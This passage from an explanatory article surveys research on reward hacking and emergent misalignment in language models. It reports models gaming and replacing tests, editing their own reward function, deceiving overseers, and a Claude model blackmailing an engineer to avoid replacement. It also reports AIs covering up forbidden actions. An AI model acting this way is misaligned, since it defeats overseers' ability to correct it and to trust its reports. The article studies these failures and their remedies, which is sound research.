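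They call the change of prompt recontextualization. The group's later work reverses the direction of this change as a possible remedy. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had allowed it. The group hopes the model will learn to behave well without being told to.

### When the reward is wrong

The maze experiments changed the situations while keeping the reward function fixed. *Steering RL Training*, a project that grew out of Neel Nanda's training programme for safety researchers, instead varied whether the scoring had a flaw, using the same programming problems each time. It used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the flawed version, the model's code could replace the function that ran the tests, and the prompt mentioned that function only by name.

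Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of answers. It found the flaw in the scoring after about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training it gamed the tests 79% of the time. In another 14% of answers, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the function. When the same starting model was trained on the same problems without the flaw, it gamed the tests about 0% of the time.

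The team then tried to repair the training without fixing the flaw. They used a perfect detector to remove every gamed answer from the updates, but the final model still gamed the tests 0.9% of the time. Correct answers that also replaced the test function had stayed in the data and became more common during training. This is a milder version of what happened to GPT-4o-mini. Penalising the gamed answers instead of removing them brought the rate down to about 0%, so in this case changing the reward worked better than cleaning the data.

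The experiment also bears on Turner's expectation that a desired value would weaken gradually as mistakes in the reward accumulate. With imperfect detectors, most runs either stayed almost free of gaming or jumped to a rate of 40–60%. A detector's overall accuracy did not reliably predict which would happen. With penalties from a detector that was right 90% of the time, gaming averaged 15%, because one of the three runs had a high rate. Penalties from a detector that read the model's internal activity eliminated gaming, even though it was right only 80% of the time. These results look more like a tipping point than a gradual decline, though there were only a few runs of each kind.

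### From gaming tests to altering rewards

Qwen3-4B earned reward directly for replacing its tests. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that allowed milder kinds of gaming, then tested whether it would go on to edit its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for the prediction that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce reward optimisers, as opposed to models that game specifications. The low rate supports him, but it comes from one model generation and one set of tasks.

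*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) later found that ordinary specification gaming doesn't require a special curriculum. Four standard OpenAI models gamed tasks after repeatedly reflecting on their earlier attempts, with no change to their weights.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two much larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of coding tasks with exploitable scoring. Both learned to exploit the scoring through reinforcement learning alone. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using an exploit, and it learned to replace a basic system program so that every test appeared to pass. Interference with scoring can evidently become common when training rewards it.

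On unfamiliar tasks, the two models gamed the scoring more than they had before training, but unevenly. They often stopped after their first attempted exploit and missed opportunities that seemed obvious to the researchers. Yudelson and Ivanov reason that a general drive for reward would have increased gaming fairly evenly wherever it was possible, and conclude that the models had instead learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. That is closer to Turner's account of situational habits than to a reward optimiser, although the researchers allow that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more consistent.

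### Does gaming spread to other behaviour?

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They told a Claude model about ways to game tests, in its prompt or through specially written documents, and then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Once the model had learned to game the tests, it also misbehaved in unrelated settings, such as by deceiving its overseers or undermining safety research. Other researchers had already seen a similar spread after fine-tuning models on insecure code.

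In one remedy, called inoculation prompting, developers keep the flawed tests but add a sentence to the training prompt saying that gaming them is acceptable. The model still learns to game the tests, but the habit spreads much less to other behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that this was the most reliable remedy in the Anthropic study. Azarbal and colleagues did nearly the reverse when they removed an instruction that encouraged gaming, and their model learned a bad habit from honest answers.

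Replications in 2026 gave mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion weights in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models regularly learned to game tests, but this did not consistently lead to broader misalignment. When hints about the exploits came only in the prompt, the worst-affected models in the main runs had an overall misalignment score of only about 4–6%. Much of the effect came from one evaluation, which tested whether a model would harm a colleague for its own advantage. The rate on that evaluation was as high as 65% in a model that had trained on documents about gaming tests. Inoculation prompting brought no clear benefit in the one model they tried it on.

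Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misbehaviour beyond gaming itself. They also tried the opposite of inoculation, using training prompts that condemned gaming in extreme terms, to see if a model that learned to defy them would become worse in general. It didn't. The same two models do become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. One possible explanation is that nobody had trained them on documents about gaming. Such documents might lead a model to treat gaming as part of a bad character.

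Jose and Stastny, by contrast, reproduced both of Anthropic's main results in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model misbehaved more widely after learning to game, and inoculation prompting kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that had never learned to game. Golechha and colleagues had suggested that misbehaviour spread little in their models because the models could memorise a few simple exploits. That can't be the whole explanation, since Jose and Stastny also used simple exploits and saw more spread, while Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied ones and saw less.

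Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning began, which would be useful if developers could not control the later training. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting gaming as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. After training on them, the model approved of gaming when asked directly, in debates and when judging its own answers. But when it learned to game, its combined misbehaviour score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between gaming and bad behaviour. Documents that linked gaming to new ethical opinions shifted the model's later opinions as intended, so the method seems to fail when it has to override what the model has already learned.

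Inoculation prompting has weaknesses too. In *Steering RL Training*, some models trained this way rarely gamed tests once the prompt was removed, while others did so almost always. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that wider misbehaviour can also return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt, even if it has the opposite meaning. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, when a model trained on its own answers or on examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic used the method. A developer who tests such a model only with ordinary questions could therefore wrongly conclude that the method had worked.

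## Language model experiments on training data

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Before developers train a language model to act as an AI assistant, they train it on a great deal of text about AIs. Some of this text is science fiction about murderous computers, and some is research predicting that advanced AIs will deceive the people who train them. In March 2025, Turner argued that such text could help cause the behaviour it describes, and called this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model that learns to predict passages about deceptive AIs may come to associate AIs with deception, and that association may influence what it does when developers later train it to act as an AI. Self-fulfilling misalignment is a special case of Pope's claim that behaviour follows the available data.

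An Anthropic experiment had already found that models gamed tasks more often after training on documents about this behavior. Another study found that a passage about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was the training text that most influenced a model's stated wish not to be shut down. A commenter replied that the second most influential passage suggested that the model would understand self-preservation even without stories about AIs.

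Turner wanted researchers to build a dataset for measuring the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on small models. If one worked, he wanted a large developer to try it at full scale. The remedies he suggested included removing pessimistic text about AI, adding optimistic text, and giving the assistant an invented name with no bad associations. Another was gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from chosen text to a part of the network that developers can later remove. Anthropic has since studied a similar way to switch off a model's knowledge of dangerous technical subjects.

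Developers could also label text instead of removing it. Pope had cited an early test of this, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which Tomek Korbak and colleagues published in 2023. Automatic scorers rated passages for faults such as toxic language, and the researchers marked each passage as good or bad before training. The model learned from both kinds, and users could then request good text by starting with the good marker. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by corrections. But the scorers serve much the same purpose as a reward function, so the study supports applying human preferences earlier in training and doesn't show that good data can replace them.

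Several readers worried that people would use Turner's argument to blame those who write about the dangers of AI. Turner added a note that developers should change how they train AIs, not what people discuss, and doubted that self-censorship could matter among trillions of words of training text. One commenter reasoned that if unfiltered text does cause misalignment, developers will learn that they need to filter it only if people talk about misaligned AI. Another expected a sufficiently capable AI to rediscover deception by itself. Turner answered that he was worried about models expecting AIs to deceive, not about models knowing that deception exists.

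### Changing what models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI with a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the documents, and repeated other text to fill the gap. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus invented news articles, research papers, film summaries and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, while the other's showed them behaving badly.

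To score the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that would be useful to an AI with almost any goal. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the designing AI's goals. The researchers put every question in eight formats, with the two actions in both orders. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, based on a textbook, tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

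The table shows how often the models in the study by Tice and colleagues chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results after post-training, with no system prompt.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Matching questions | Textbook questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
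| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones and worked better than removing text about AI. All four models received identical post-training, which shrank the advantage of the good examples from about 36 percentage points to 22. The good examples lowered average scores on seven standard tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 points.

The bad examples fit Turner's hypothesis less well. They made no difference on the textbook questions, and after post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained only on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already been trained on examples of it. But the effect depended on when they added the examples. When they did so only near the end of pretraining, misalignment after post-training was about 45%, compared with 35%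 for ordinary text.

Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining brought misalignment down to 15% after post-training, almost as low as the 13% from spreading ten times as many examples throughout pretraining. Developers can therefore improve an existing model without starting again. Turner had advised concentrating on the early and middle stages of training, but this result gives little support to the idea that early training matters most, at least for a model that only reads text and can't resist its training.

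Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The ordinary model's 45% may therefore reflect a weak preference more than a tendency to misbehave, especially as this model had the strongest bias towards one position. Choosing between two written options also shows what a model predicts an AI would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do with real tools. Ordinary training can produce similar results too. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size that wasn't trained on the added documents, scored 15% on the matching questions after its own post-training.

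Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including classic novels rewritten to feature a kind AI companion. These stories did much worse than the documents about high-stakes situations, perhaps because those documents resembled the test. Adding good examples barely changed the models' broad personality traits, such as extraversion. The researchers trained each model only once, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning.

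### A larger model and harder tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, added reinforcement learning, which the earlier study lacked. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from the earlier study and a second on the same number of bad documents, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

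On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than before. They shrank further on the textbook questions. On more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents usually scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the model trained on bad documents did best. The good documents helped most clearly on a blackmail test. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

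OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment failures of any kind may make a model more sensitive to them, so it later learns good behaviour faster. This would also explain why bad examples sometimes helped in the smaller models. In most of the conversation tests, further reinforcement learning improved behaviour more than the choice of documents did, even though its tasks weren't designed to teach good behaviour.

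The experiment wasn't an exact replication. It used fewer documents and added them only after pretraining, so using more documents or adding them earlier might have worked. Still, it is the more relevant result for developers who want to know whether these particular documents would help a modern reasoning model. The documents changed answers to questions that closely resembled them, and had little consistent effect elsewhere.

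### The same code for a different reason

Post-training data can change a model's behavior on subjects that seem unrelated to the data. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without disclosing the flaw. The examples contained nothing about the assistant's opinions. Yet on a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

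Their most useful control kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples showed almost no wider misalignment. The original result therefore depended on the combination of code and context, which made the assistant look malicious in one dataset and helpful in the other.

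If a language model simulates many characters, as Marks and colleagues argue, fine-tuning may shift weight towards those that best predict the training examples. Suppose a malicious character starts with 1% of the weight and a helpful one with 99%. If the malicious character would slip a flaw into the code half the time and the helpful one only 1% of the time, a single flawed answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, raising its weight to about 34%. A second raises it to about 96%. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both characters would write it, so the example favours neither. Real training is far more gradual and doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the example shows how the same answer can affect a model differently depending on the request.

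This supports the shard theorists' emphasis on context. It also makes their research priority harder to carry out, because someone inspecting the code alone could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the harmless one. Tice and colleagues tested whether including their good examples in the pretraining text would prevent emergent misalignment, and found that it did not.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

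Anthropic applied these ideas to its own products. In one of its tests, an AI at a fictional company learns that an engineer is about to replace it and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude's safety training was ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. In one such test, it misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

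The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which it declined to misbehave in similar dilemmas, but this lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%. The perfect-labels study had also removed an instruction before training, but GPT-4o-mini learned a bad habit from the resulting data.

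Even so, the models trained on test-like dilemmas hardly improved on a separate, broader behaviour audit. A very different dataset did better. In it, a user rather than the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and Claude gives a considered answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should think and act. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice produced the same result on the blackmail-style tests as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the best overall score on the audit.

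The quality of the answers seems to have been essential. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour on the tests rose to 19%, barely better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from good reasons than from good actions alone. But rewriting may also have improved the advice in other ways, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those improvements from the effect of better reasoning.

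Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Fiction produced poor results in the smaller models, but Anthropic's stories narrated how characters reached their decisions, and many showed them setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. They were also used to train more capable models. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered. The benefit of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, in contrast to OpenAI's result after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

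Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The update is a statement of research plans and includes no measured failure rate. But its assessment is compatible with the earlier results, which come from older models and a limited set of tests and include a clear failure to generalise. Training on some datasets generalises much better than training on others, and developers mostly discover which by trying them.

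### Data compared with reward

Most of these experiments show only that training data matter. Betley and colleagues changed the examples a model imitated, and Tice and colleagues changed a model's pretraining text. Neither group trained a comparison model with a better reward function, so their results can't show whether a developer would do more good by improving the data or the reward. OpenAI compared the effects of different documents with those of reinforcement learning, but it never varied the reward.

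*Teaching Claude Why* comes somewhat closer. In one experiment, the researchers took existing reinforcement learning tasks, left the users' harmful requests unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model didn't need. Misbehaviour on the blackmail-style tests fell slightly but significantly faster. This result, obtained in a large model without a new reward function, is evidence for choosing training situations carefully. The researchers also report that using their test-like dilemmas in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, had similar effects to training the model to imitate good answers to them.

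But when they used the preference model that normally supplies rewards to select examples of good behaviour, the resulting dataset worked even worse than the one that reached only 15%. They think the preference model was a poor measure of how an AI should act in these situations. A faulty measure of good behaviour can therefore spoil a dataset as well as a reward, which supports Hilton's argument that the two problems overlap.

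Reward can change a model's character. Developers now design their models' personalities, according to the RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using users' thumbs-up ratings of its answers. The model began to flatter people absurdly and encourage bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company's tests before release hadn't caught the problem.

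Heavier reinforcement learning may strain a carefully taught character further. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a post sceptical of relying on such characters to make superintelligent AI safe, points out that this training differs greatly from how a person learns. After enough of it, a model might keep Claude's familiar quirks but no longer resemble a person who has them. The persistence Anthropic measured is evidence against rapid loss, but only under rewards that favoured harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their data to stop a model from learning to game tasks that reward gaming, and they say developers still need to make rewards consistent with the constitution.
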